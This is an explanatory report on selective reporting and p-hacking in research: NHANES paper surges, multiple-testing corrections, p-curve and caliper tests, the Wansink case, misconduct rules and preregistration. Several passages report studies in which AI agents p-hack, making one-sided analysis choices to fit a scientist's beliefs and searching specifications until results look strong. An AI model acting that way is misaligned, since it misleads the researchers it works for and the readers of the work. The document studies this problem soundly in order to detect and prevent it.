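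A language model would produce more comments. One might be that a survey can't prove that screens cause short sleep, and another might be a question about why the author measured sleep on school nights only. These are useful, and the author might soften her conclusion in response. But the specification is defensible, and human experts passed most of the belief-driven analyses they reviewed in the experiment by Miao and colleagues.

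The checker might also ask for a few alternative analyses to see whether the result holds, but the author already has 99 and can choose which to send.

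## Signs of selective reporting across many papers

Selective reporting is easier to notice across many papers than in a single one. If a field's results cluster just past the significance threshold, or if hundreds of teams report separate findings from the same dataset, researchers have probably left other results out.

### The NHANES papers

The closest real case so far to mass-produced selective findings involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which interviews and examines about 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year cycle. The data are free, as are software packages that download and organise them. The latest release has more than 700 variables, which gives about 245,000 possible pairs before anyone chooses an age range or controls.

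*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) covers 341 papers from 147 journals, each reporting a significant link between one predictor and one health condition. The papers came from a search of two databases for work published between January 2014 and 9 October 2024. Titles had to contain "NHANES", a word such as "association" or "correlation", and either "cross-sectional" or "population". Two researchers screened the results, and a third settled disagreements.

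| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

Most of the papers followed a template. Authors chose a condition with many causes, such as depression, and a single possible predictor, such as a blood marker or a diet score. They typically adjusted for factors such as age, sex, smoking and education, then reported how the odds of having the condition changed with the predictor. They could produce another paper by changing one variable or by swapping the predictor and the outcome. For example, one paper used C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to predict gum disease, and another treated the same protein as the outcome.

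A formulaic paper can still be correct. The evidence of selective reporting comes mainly from which survey years the papers used. Suchak and colleagues judged that ten of 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a score based on blood cell counts, had used only some of the available years. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes. One used data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020.

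Choosing which years to analyze is an easy way to p-hack. Ten survey cycles contain 55 unbroken runs of years, and each run gives a slightly different p-value. But authors can have innocent reasons to leave years out. The pandemic interrupted the 2019–2020 cycle, for example, and two of the 14 papers omitted only data from after 2018. Suchak and colleagues could not tell which authors had chosen their years after seeing the results.

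### Correcting for multiple tests

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each paper treated its result as a single test, but together the papers include at least 28 tests on one survey.

Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests protects against even one false positive, but it also discards many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It aims to keep the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones, at or below 5%. Suppose a researcher tests five possible causes of short sleep in teenagers. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit:

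limit = 0.05 × rank / number of tests

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

She then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, 0.028, and accepts it along with every smaller one. So 0.022 counts as a finding even though it is above its own limit, but 0.045 doesn't count. If she had used 0.05 divided by five as the limit for every p-value, only the first result would have counted.

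Suchak and colleagues used a stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, which allows for any kind of correlation between the tests. With 28 tests, it divides every limit by about 3.9. Only 13 of the 28 associations with depression remained significant.

That result depends on the choice of method. All 28 p-values would have passed the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because its limit for the largest p-value is 0.05 and all 28 were below that. Any list that contains only significant results would also pass, because the failed tests are not counted.

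The lower figure is still reasonable if some failed tests went unpublished. If researchers had tried 100 predictors of depression and published only the 28 that worked, the ordinary method would keep the same 13 associations, as it would for any total between about 100 and 300. But nobody knows how many predictors researchers tried, so readers can't apply the right correction.

### What connects the surge to AI

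OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but the number of papers that year was already eight times the earlier average. Something else must have started the rise, although language models may have accelerated it.

The share of papers with a primary author based in China also rose, from 2 of 25 (up to 2020) to 292 of 316 (from 2021 onwards). This could reflect pressure to publish, paper mills, AI or a combination.

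*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) found 411 NHANES papers between January 2021 and July 2025 that studied the same predictor and outcome in the same national population as another paper. In one year, six papers linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. Redundant papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled.

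The researchers tested whether AI could help produce such papers by using language models to rewrite published articles as three "new" manuscripts with altered numbers. Each took about two hours. They ran the manuscripts through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that many publishers use. No single source matched more than 5% of the text, so none would have raised the usual warning. This shows that a language model can disguise a copied paper, but not that the 411 papers were produced with one.

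The problem extends beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health and biomedical datasets and used the number of papers from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the next three years. In 2025, nine datasets exceeded the forecast range. Together they accounted for 23,005 papers that year, about 11,600 more than forecast.

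Growth in papers using the nine datasets took off at different times. NHANES papers broke from the trend in 2023, papers on a US database of drug side effects followed in 2024, and papers on two other datasets accelerated most in 2025. Authors may have been discovering new datasets one after another. Some growth also has ordinary causes, such as the release of new data by UK Biobank, a large British health study. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider can't easily distinguish a paper mill from many individuals who each use a language model.

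Signs of AI in the text also cannot establish selective reporting. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) summarises an estimate by Holzwarth and colleagues that 89% of open-access biomedical papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. At that rate, AI wording barely helps distinguish suspicious papers from ordinary ones. Readers also cannot tell from the wording who ran the analysis or how many times.

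The case for AI involvement is therefore circumstantial. None of these studies had access to the authors' prompts, code or discarded results.

### Journals' rules for public datasets

Some publishers now restrict such papers. Frontiers, which published 22% of the papers in the original NHANES study, requires simple analyses of public data to include either an experiment that supports the finding or new data from the authors' own institution (*Cutting through fast-churn science*, 2025). It introduced the rule in mid-2024 for Mendelian randomisation, a method that uses genetic differences to study cause and effect, and made it explicit for NHANES papers in 2025.

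Submissions of Mendelian randomisation papers to Frontiers fell by 61% in the first month. By September 2025, the publisher had rejected 5,513 of them, along with 1,382 NHANES papers. *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a MedPage Today article, reports that Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 papers in a year for being simple queries of public data, and that more than 3,000 of those used NHANES.

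An unnamed publisher in the STM report took a similar approach to what it called "fast-turn science". After a sudden rise in submissions based on one type of public dataset, its staff wrote rules on validation and quality, then began rejecting papers without peer review if they did not meet those rules. They also tracked whether submissions changed, whether quality improved and whether rejection letters explained the rules clearly. STM calls the policy a success but gives no figures.

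Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, write that Frontiers and the nonprofit publisher PLOS no longer consider studies based only on NHANES without additional research. PLOS's own announcement is milder. It mentions common standards for the research question and the age of the dataset, and asks authors for a completed STROBE checklist, which covers the reporting of observational studies.

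The *Journal of Global Health* has introduced its own checklist for papers that use public datasets. NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* reports that Rumi Chunara, a researcher who sometimes works with public data, considers the new policies reasonable and says such checklists take a lot of time but improve the work. A checklist still depends on authors to disclose the analyses they left out.

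Requiring new data is a stronger safeguard. If a reported link is a false positive, one new test on independent data has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant link in the same direction. This protection weakens if the author also lets an AI agent search the second dataset until it finds the same link.

Maupin and colleagues warn that these rules may also push weak papers to other journals or datasets. Spick and colleagues would go further and have data holders control access and require researchers to preregister their analyses. Controlling access has not been enough by itself. Researchers need an institutional licence to use TriNetX, a database of medical records, yet the number of papers using it rose eightfold between 2022 and 2025. A large Chinese study of ageing requires researchers to apply for access, and the number of papers using it nearly tripled.

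Another option is to test all the pairs at once. *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* does this for ten cycles of NHANES, covering every pair of an exposure and a health measure that had at least 500 participants and appeared in more than one cycle. Once such an atlas exists, a paper on one pair adds little unless it examines that pair more carefully.

### The p-curve

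Statistical tests can also check for selective reporting in results from any dataset. One such test uses the p-curve, which is the distribution of the significant p-values in a group of studies.

Suppose 100 significant results all come from tests of effects that do not exist, and each researcher ran only one test. Every p-value below 0.05 is then equally likely, so about 20 of the 100 will fall between 0.04 and 0.05. When effects are real, p-values near zero are the most common, and the number falls towards 0.05. A rise in the number of p-values just below 0.05 suggests that researchers kept trying analyses until they reached significance.

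*Circulating lipoprotein(a) levels and steatotic liver disease related to metabolic dysfunction*, a review that combined earlier studies, found 16 significant results, of which 13 had p-values below 0.025. If there were no effect and no selection, each result would have a 50% chance of being in the lower half. The chance of 13 or more would be:

(560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 1.1%

The figures in brackets are the number of ways to get 13, 14, 15 or 16 results in the lower half, out of 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities.

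The review cited the p-curve as evidence that selective reporting and p-hacking were unlikely to explain the effect. This inference is too strong, because a researcher who runs many tests and reports the smallest p-value produces the same shape. The review's power estimates are another reason for caution. The p-curve put the power of the significant results (their chance of detecting the effect) at 99%, but the median study had only a 19.7% chance of detecting the average effect. Selection or wide variation in effects between studies could explain the difference.

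### Too many results just past the threshold

A caliper test compares the number of results just above the significance threshold, usually a z-statistic of 1.96, with the number just below it. Without selection, two narrow bands on either side of the threshold should contain similar numbers of results. If a set of papers has 40 results just above the threshold and 20 just below it, the probability of getting 40 or more of the 60 above it by chance is about 0.7%.

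A hump of results near the significance threshold could come from p-hacking or from journals rejecting papers that fell short. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) notes that the two are generally impossible to separate without further assumptions. It also points out that real effects can produce such a hump, so a caliper test can raise false alarms.

When many papers round their results coarsely, they also create a small spike in z-statistics at 2, even if nobody has p-hacked. For example, an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 appears to give a z-statistic of exactly 2, just past the threshold, but the unrounded numbers could give anything from about 1 to about 5.

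*When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) introduces a test that is much less sensitive to rounding. It measures how far the published results are from the nearest distribution that honest reporting could have produced. Faridani applied it to 19,155 test statistics from 641 articles in leading economics journals. The articles used four research designs, including randomised trials, and in all four the test found distortions that neither chance nor rounding could explain. Seven older tests were less consistent, and their results depended on how he corrected for rounding.

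Faridani also examined 17,680 tests from 5,310 large medical trials and found no significant distortion with any method. Medicine may have less selective reporting, since many trials must register their outcomes in advance, or its selective reporting may take a form that these methods can't detect.

### The z-curve

The z-curve uses significant results to estimate how many tests researchers ran in total. It converts p-values to z-statistics and fits a statistical model to those above 1.96. It then uses the shape of the fitted distribution to estimate the expected discovery rate, the share of all tests, published or not, that would have been significant.

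Say a field has published 100 results, of which 90 are significant, and the z-curve puts the expected discovery rate at 30%. The number of tests needed to get 90 significant results is then:

90 / 0.30 = 300

Only 100 results appeared in print, so about 200 are missing. They could be whole unpublished studies or specifications that researchers tried and dropped, and the z-curve can't distinguish between the two.

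The method also estimates the expected replication rate, the share of significant results that would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly. In psychology, *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value* applied it to research on whether bodily states influence motivation. Both rates were low, and they remained below 60% even in a check that doubled the number of effects in the dataset.

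The z-curve's margins of error are reliable with at least 100 significant results, according to Replication Index, the website of Ulrich Schimmack, one of the method's developers. Few papers report close to that many.

### An agent can search past the threshold

Early tests for p-hacking assumed that researchers stop once they reach p < 0.05, but with an AI agent it takes little effort to keep trying analyses and report the best result.

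Elliott and colleagues compare two strategies for selective reporting. In the "threshold" approach, a researcher tries other analyses only if her preferred one isn't significant. This causes a sudden break in the p-curve at 0.05, and sometimes a hump below it. In the "minimum" approach, she runs all the analyses and reports the smallest p-value. The whole curve then shifts towards zero, usually without a hump or a break. Of the tests they examined, only those that check whether the curve is steeper than honest research allows can detect this shift, and they often miss it.

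A simple calculation shows that the hump disappears when no effect exists and every researcher runs several independent tests and reports only the smallest p-value.

| Tests per researcher | Researchers with a significant result | Share of significant p-values below 0.025 | Share between 0.04 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 62% | 13% |
| 100 | 99% | 93% | 1% |

If each researcher runs 100 tests, nearly every one gets a significant result, hardly any of the reported p-values are close to 0.05, and the p-curve looks like strong evidence of a real effect. Correlation between specifications would make this change in the p-curve smaller but would not reverse it.

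Faridani proves that in some cases no test of the published results can detect selective reporting. For example, true effects in a field might follow a bell curve while every researcher runs two analyses and reports the larger result. Each published number is then a true effect plus the larger of two random errors. A second field with larger true effects and completely honest researchers could produce exactly the same distribution, so a reader who sees only the published numbers cannot tell which field they came from.

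He also gives a condition for when this happens. Let k be the number of analyses each researcher runs, ρ the correlation between their results, and s the standard deviation of a bell-shaped part of the variation in true effects, measured in standard errors. Reporting the largest result is undetectable if:

s² ≥ (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/k)

For 100 specifications with a correlation of 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198, so s must be at least 0.45. True effects that vary by about half a standard error in this way are therefore enough to hide a search through 100 specifications. An unlimited number of specifications would barely raise the minimum s.

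This assumes that researchers report the largest result regardless of the threshold. If they search only when their first result is not significant, they always leave a break at the threshold that a large enough sample can reveal. Miao and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents go further than people, since the gap in z-statistics between opposing beliefs was far wider for agents than for human teams.

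### Have p-values changed since ChatGPT?

The closest evidence comes from psychology and was not collected to study AI. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* covers 240,355 articles published from 2004 to 2024. It separates strong p-values (below 0.01) from weak ones (from 0.01 to just under 0.05). The Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* explains that weak results have historically been much less likely to replicate. Over the 20 years, the typical study's p-values became markedly stronger in every branch of psychology.

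This probably reflects mostly real improvement, because psychologists began to reform their methods in the early 2010s, long before they had language models. The data end in 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so the study can't show how those agents have affected the literature.

Even with later data, a continued fall in the share of weak p-values would be hard to interpret. It could mean that studies are getting better, or that researchers are running more tests and reporting only the best result. If researchers test real effects with 80% power, about 26% of their significant p-values will be weak. If they test nonexistent effects and run one test each, the share is 80%. But if they run 100 independent tests of nonexistent effects and report only the best, it drops to 36%.

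### Evidence against a field, not a paper

Even when one of these methods detects selection, it rarely identifies the papers responsible, and an editor can't retract a paper just because it belongs to a suspicious group. About half of the 2025 papers on the nine fast-growing datasets were in excess of the expected trend, but that figure doesn't show which half. Similarly, a caliper test can find 20 too many results above the threshold without showing which 20.

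The usual paper based on survey data has one main finding, which is too few for a p-curve. Some psychology papers, however, report enough separate experiments for their own p-curve, and an author who has published dozens of similar studies may have enough results for a test across those studies.

The test paper on teenagers' sleep reports a simple association from a public survey, so a publisher with strict rules on public datasets might reject it before peer review. But the publisher would reject an honest version for the same reason, and the author could submit the test paper to a journal without such a rule.

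The statistical tests could be applied to only one p-value. If that value is 0.001, it is far below the significance threshold. In a later p-curve of research on screens and sleep, it would count as evidence that the effect is real.

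## Misconduct offices and the Wansink case

Universities and government offices can investigate researchers as well as papers, and can collect files that journals never see. The best-known p-hacking case is that of Brian Wansink, who ran the Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University. Nearly two years after a blog post drew attention to his methods, Cornell found that he had committed misconduct, and selective analysis was only one part of that finding.

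### From a blog post to the lab's emails

Wansink's lab was famous for simple findings about eating, for example that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers lead children to eat more apples. He also contributed to the 2010 US dietary guidelines, according to WSKG's *Cornell Finds Laboratory Head Falsified Data* (2018).

In November 2016 Wansink published a blog post praising a visiting graduate student. A study at an Italian buffet restaurant had not produced the expected result, and he had given her the data and told her there must be something in it worth saving. She kept trying new analyses, and the data led to five papers. Wansink meant the story as career advice, but many readers recognised it as a description of p-hacking.

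The post did not show that any published number was wrong, so Nick Brown, a co-inventor of the GRIM test, and two colleagues checked the arithmetic in four of the buffet papers. They listed about 150 inconsistencies, including numbers of diners that did not match within or between papers. Brown told WSKG that the discrepancies were very basic, with figures that didn't add up.

P-hacking does not necessarily produce such errors, because a lab can search its data for a convenient result and still report that result correctly. Wansink's critics could make progress because his lab's papers also contained careless mistakes.

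In April 2017, Cornell initially said that the alleged errors in the four papers did not amount to scientific misconduct.

In February 2018 BuzzFeed News published emails from the lab containing information that nobody could have learned from the papers. In one, from 2013, Wansink suggested that the student split the diners into many subgroups, such as men, women, people at lunch and people eating alone, and look for a relationship in each. In another, about a different study, he hoped that a colleague could get a p-value of 0.06 below 0.05.

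### What Cornell found

A faculty committee investigated for about a year (The Washington Times, 2018). In September 2018 Cornell announced that Wansink had committed academic misconduct. According to KQED, the committee found that he had misreported research data, used problematic statistical techniques, failed to document and preserve results properly, and credited authors inappropriately.

Cornell's provost, Michael Kotlikoff, used stronger terms in a letter that November. He wrote that the committee had found falsified data, improper authorship credit and research done without the required approval, WSKG reported. Cornell described Wansink's conduct as "reckless".

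The public list puts statistical techniques and misreported data under separate headings. This suggests that the committee did not regard p-hacking by itself as falsification. Outsiders can't be sure, because Cornell refused to release the full report, saying it had to protect the anonymity of the people it interviewed.

Wansink resigned but denied any fraud or intentional misreporting. In his statement in *Wansink admits mistakes, but says there was “no fraud, no intentional misreporting”* (Retraction Watch, 2018), he said two papers had given the wrong ages for preschool children by mistake.

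*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) reports that journals retracted 18 of the lab's papers. *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, retracted six of them in a single day. Its editors could do this without having to decide whether anyone had p-hacked, because Cornell had told them that Wansink had not kept the original data and that the university could not vouch for the studies.

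Cornell also ordered Wansink to hand over data and records for everything he had published since 2005. Brown later asked what had come of this, and described the answer in *A coda to the Wansink story* (2023). Cornell had analysed only the papers linked to federal funding, which left out many that Brown and others had criticised, and it did not publish the results.

### How an investigation runs in the United States

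Federal rules explain why funding mattered. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, oversees misconduct cases in research with support from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. ORI rarely starts from scratch. The researcher's own employer, usually a university, does most of the work under a rule that the Office of Research Integrity (2025) revised:

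1. An official at the university assesses whether the allegation is credible and specific, and whether it describes misconduct under the rule.
2. If so, the university secures the relevant records and holds an inquiry, which is a first look at the evidence. It normally has 90 days.
3. If the allegation may have substance, the university begins a full investigation within 30 days and has another 180 days to complete it. It must interview the accused researcher, the person who complained and other available witnesses.
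4. A senior official decides whether misconduct occurred, and the university sends the record to ORI.
5. ORI reviews the record. It can close the case, negotiate a settlement or make its own finding of misconduct.
6. The department can then impose sanctions, from a letter of reprimand to the termination of a grant. In a separate process, it can bar someone from receiving federal funds. The researcher can contest ORI's findings before an administrative law judge.

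The rule limits research misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the research community's accepted practices. The researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence must show that misconduct is more likely than not.

Universities must apply the revised rule to allegations they receive from January 2026. The rule extends the inquiry from 60 to 90 days and defines intent, knowledge and recklessness for the first time. It also requires anyone making an allegation to bring it directly to an official. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations*, thinks this requirement is probably a response to the sharp increase in accusations on PubPeer and social media. A critical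 PubPeer comment no longer obliges a university to act unless somebody also sends it to an official.

### Two findings in 2025

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) makes very few findings of its own. The figures below come from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and a breakdown of the 2024 closures by Martin and Merrill (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight.

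| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Cases closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Closed after investigation: no misconduct | 31 | 43 |
| Closed after investigation: ORI declined to pursue | 43 | 82 |
| Closed after investigation: ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

Universities found far more misconduct than ORI's two findings in 2025 suggest. ORI "declined to pursue" 82 of the 127 cases it closed after an investigation, which means that a university had found misconduct but ORI decided a separate federal finding was unnecessary. Dividing findings by allegations doesn't give a success rate, because many of the cases began in earlier years.

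The US Office of Research Integrity is small. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* reports that the office's website listed two dozen staff in March 2025, during federal job cuts, and that the page has since disappeared. AcademicJobs' *US ORI's First 2026 Research Misconduct Case* says the office has 23 staff, a $15 million budget and usually about ten misconduct findings a year. AcademicJobs is a recruitment site, so its budget figure needs confirmation.

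Investigations are also slow and take a lot of work. The time limits allow 300 days (90 + 30 + 180) from the start of the inquiry to the end of the investigation. Universities can ask for more time, and ORI's review comes afterwards. ORI estimated that 230 institutions a year would each spend about 960 hours meeting the rule's requirements for records and reports, including 300 hours recording and transcribing interviews.

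### Other national systems

A US university that investigates its own professor may have reasons to find nothing wrong. Denmark and Sweden avoid some of this conflict of interest by having independent national boards decide misconduct cases.

Both boards can also find misconduct when a researcher has been grossly negligent. Gross negligence may be easier to prove than recklessness under the US rule, which requires the researcher to have known about the risk. But both countries define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so a board would still have to show that selective reporting was one of the three. Danish law has a second category, questionable research practices, for less serious breaches of accepted standards, which universities handle themselves. A typical case of p-hacking would probably fall into this category.

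China has relied more on national campaigns. In November 2023, after Hindawi's mass retractions, the education ministry told universities to review their recently retracted papers and report back by February 2024. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported that the country was intensifying its crackdown on misconduct. Reviewing retractions is a quick way to find paper mill customers, but it covers only papers that somebody has already caught.

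### Is leaving out 99 analyses falsification?

The US definition of falsification includes "changing or omitting data or results" so that the research record does not accurately represent the research. The test paper leaves out 99 of the 100 specifications its author ran, and lawyers could read the definition as covering that omission or not.

On the broad reading, this is falsification because the 99 estimates are results and she omitted them. ORI's definition of the research record includes journal articles, and this article misleads readers by presenting one estimate as though it were what the data showed. Some of the omitted estimates pointed in the opposite direction.

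On the narrow reading, she omitted nothing that the definition covers. The survey data are public and complete, and the paper accurately describes the analysis it reports. Every researcher leaves out some exploratory work, and no journal would print all of it. Her choice of specification was defensible, so any dispute about it could count as a difference of opinion. If she kept the agent's session log, her lawyer could add that the full research record contains all 100 results.

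The two sides could also dispute whether her conduct was a significant departure from accepted practices, which a misconduct finding requires. Her defence could cite the survey in which more than 60% of researchers admitted to selectively reporting outcomes. However, ORI defines accepted practices partly by professional codes and funders' policies, which even a widespread practice can violate.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail when a paper doesn't mention the other analyses. Cornell had a blog post describing the search and still listed statistical techniques separately from misreported data. The broad reading is much stronger if the author makes a false statement, such as claiming she ran only one analysis or that she chose it before seeing the results.

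### Who intended what?

Even if the omission is falsification, the university must prove the researcher's state of mind. The agent cannot be accused, since the rule applies to individuals. Some institutions have ruled out the defence that the software did it. The University of Oregon's *Allegations of Research Misconduct/Research Integrity* covers misconduct that someone commits through tools, including AI. Ohio State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* quotes a similar policy from the National Science Foundation. Oregon still requires proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

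For the test paper, the legal position depends on what the author knew about the 100 results.

If the researcher compared the results of the agent's 100 specifications and picked the one she liked, she intended to leave out the rest. If she didn't open them but knew the agent had run 100, she at least knew she was reporting one of many. If she had no idea how many it had run, the university would have to prove recklessness, which means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind* (2026), she must have known of the risk in her particular circumstances, and it is not enough that she should have been more careful.

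General warnings about AI may not meet that standard. Thomas and colleagues write that autonomous AI research systems often p-hack without human direction. But experiments on coding agents have had mixed results, and the researcher may never have read about them. The rule therefore gives more protection to a researcher who never looks at what her agent discarded than to one who checks.

Universities already have to judge senior scientists who fail to notice a junior colleague's misconduct. *Defining “recklessness” in research misconduct proceedings* (2023) describes how institutions struggle to distinguish recklessness from negligence, particularly when the accused supervised the work. A researcher who delegates an analysis to an AI agent is in much the same position as that supervisor.

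AI also weakens one of the usual signs of intent. ORI's guidance lists falsifications that all support a given hypothesis as evidence that someone acted intentionally and knowingly. A person who makes 20 choices that all favour her theory probably knows she is favouring it. But in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents made one-sided choices after reading only a description of a scientist's beliefs. The prompt would be better evidence of intent, because it would show whether the researcher merely mentioned her belief or told the agent to find support for it.

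ORI's August 2026 guidance on generative AI leaves the definition of misconduct unchanged. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* summarises its main points. If a researcher uses AI to process data and does not disclose that use, or misdescribes it, a university may treat that as evidence of fabrication or falsification. Disclosure helps a researcher's defence but does not guarantee that it will succeed. If an AI tool alters research data, the researcher has to prove that the alteration was an honest error.

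The agent behind the test paper altered no data. But if the author wrote that she had done the analysis herself, a university might find it easier to prove that statement false than to prove that omitting 99 specifications amounts to falsification.

### The power to take records

A journal can ask an author for her files and reject or retract the paper if she refuses, but a university can take them. Whenever possible, the university must secure the evidence before or when it tells the researcher about the allegation, so that she has no time to delete anything.

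The Office of Research Integrity's *Research Records* (2025) lists what a university may need to collect, including copies of hard drives, statistics files and metadata showing when someone created or changed a file. It does not mention AI session logs, but it covers whatever the researcher used to generate data, document results and draw conclusions, which would include a log of the agent's work. Such a log could show an investigator the discarded analyses and the prompts that led to them. In Wansink's case, comparable information became public only through emails.

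The log may be hard to obtain. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, by the consulting firm Ankura, points out that the evidence may be on a personal device, on an AI company's servers or in a chat that disappears. It adds that ORI has not specified which AI materials researchers should keep. Arizona tells its researchers to keep all their chat logs, but other universities may not.

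The rule on missing records helps only in some cases. It counts as evidence of misconduct if a researcher knowingly destroys records after learning of an allegation, or says she has them and refuses to hand them over. The rule does not treat a missing log the same way if she deleted it months earlier in a routine cleanup or never saved one.

### What a misconduct office would see in the test paper

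Nothing in the test paper would lead a reader to make a credible and specific allegation, so most probably no investigation would begin. *JAMA*'s six retractions came about because the author had not kept the data, but nobody could make that complaint about the test paper, because its data come from a public survey.

But suppose a colleague had watched her work with the agent and reported her to the university. If the research had no Public Health Service support, ORI would have no authority over the case, although the university could still apply its own standards. If it did, an official would first have to decide whether leaving out 99 analyses could be falsification. On the narrow reading it could not, and the case would end.

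Under the broad reading, the university would take her computer and look for the session log. From the log, the committee could learn in an afternoon that she had run 100 specifications, and perhaps whether she had opened the results. The committee might still clear her of misconduct, because it could not prove that she knew of any risk. But the rule allows a university to alert a journal to unreliable data even while a case is pending. The editor could then ask her for the other 99 results.

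## Comparing the paper with a plan made beforehand

A misconduct office looks for discarded analyses only after somebody complains. If researchers publish a plan before they have results, any reader can compare it with the paper to look for selective reporting. The comparison works only if the plan is specific, the researchers wrote it before they saw the results, and somebody checks.

### Registries, preregistration and Registered Reports

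Before a clinical trial starts, researchers enter it in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The dated entry lists the primary outcome, which is the main thing the trial will measure, and any secondary outcomes. US and EU law requires registration for many trials.

Preregistration extends the idea to other fields, including psychology and economics. Researchers usually post their hypotheses and analysis plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, and nobody has to approve them.

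Suppose the sleep researcher registers a plan to analyse self-reported sleep on school nights. If her paper reports sleep recorded by a wristband instead, a reader who opens the plan can ask what happened to the self-reports. She can still make this change, and may have had a good reason for it, but she should disclose it in the paper. If Brian Wansink's lab had registered a plan for its buffet study, readers could have seen that the planned result was missing.

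In a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan itself. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes the format, which *Cortex* launched in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer. The authors first submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan. If the editor and reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the finished paper whatever the results. The authors can then make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's permission, but they can add exploratory analyses.

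Registered Reports remove much of the motive for selective reporting, because the journal will publish a null result too. They also make changes from the plan easier to notice. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that reviewers of a Registered Report assess both the plan and the final manuscript, whereas reviewers of an ordinary preregistered study may never open the plan.

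### Switched outcomes in five medical journals

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with a protocol from before the trial began or, if none was public, with the registry entry. They counted declared changes to outcomes as correct reporting, because the CONSORT reporting guideline allows researchers to change outcomes as long as the paper says so.

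Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without saying that they were new.

The 87% includes some fairly small lapses, such as leaving out one of a dozen secondary outcomes. Fewer trials, 13 (19%), had the more serious failure of leaving out at least one planned primary outcome.

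The project did not test whether the changes favoured significant results. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined this, with outcome switching favouring significant results in half the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a similar pattern in a 2024 study of stroke trials, where negative findings tended to go with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones.

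The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

The *BMJ* published the two letters it received as online comments and formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter.

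The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration and protocol. This comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial. That journal and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although their papers included unplanned ones. Editors at *Annals* wrote that planning outcomes in advance was important but "not an altar at which to worship", and that registry entries were often vague or out of date.

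The complaint about registries has some merit. For one trial, the team found that two registries and a protocol from the same period each listed a different set of outcomes. But none of the *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so the registry was the only record a reader could use.

The team published all its data, and feedback revealed only two errors among 756 discrepancies. By contrast, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in its rebuttal on one trial, confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment.

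### Fewer positive results in Registered Reports

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but in only 44% of the Registered Reports.

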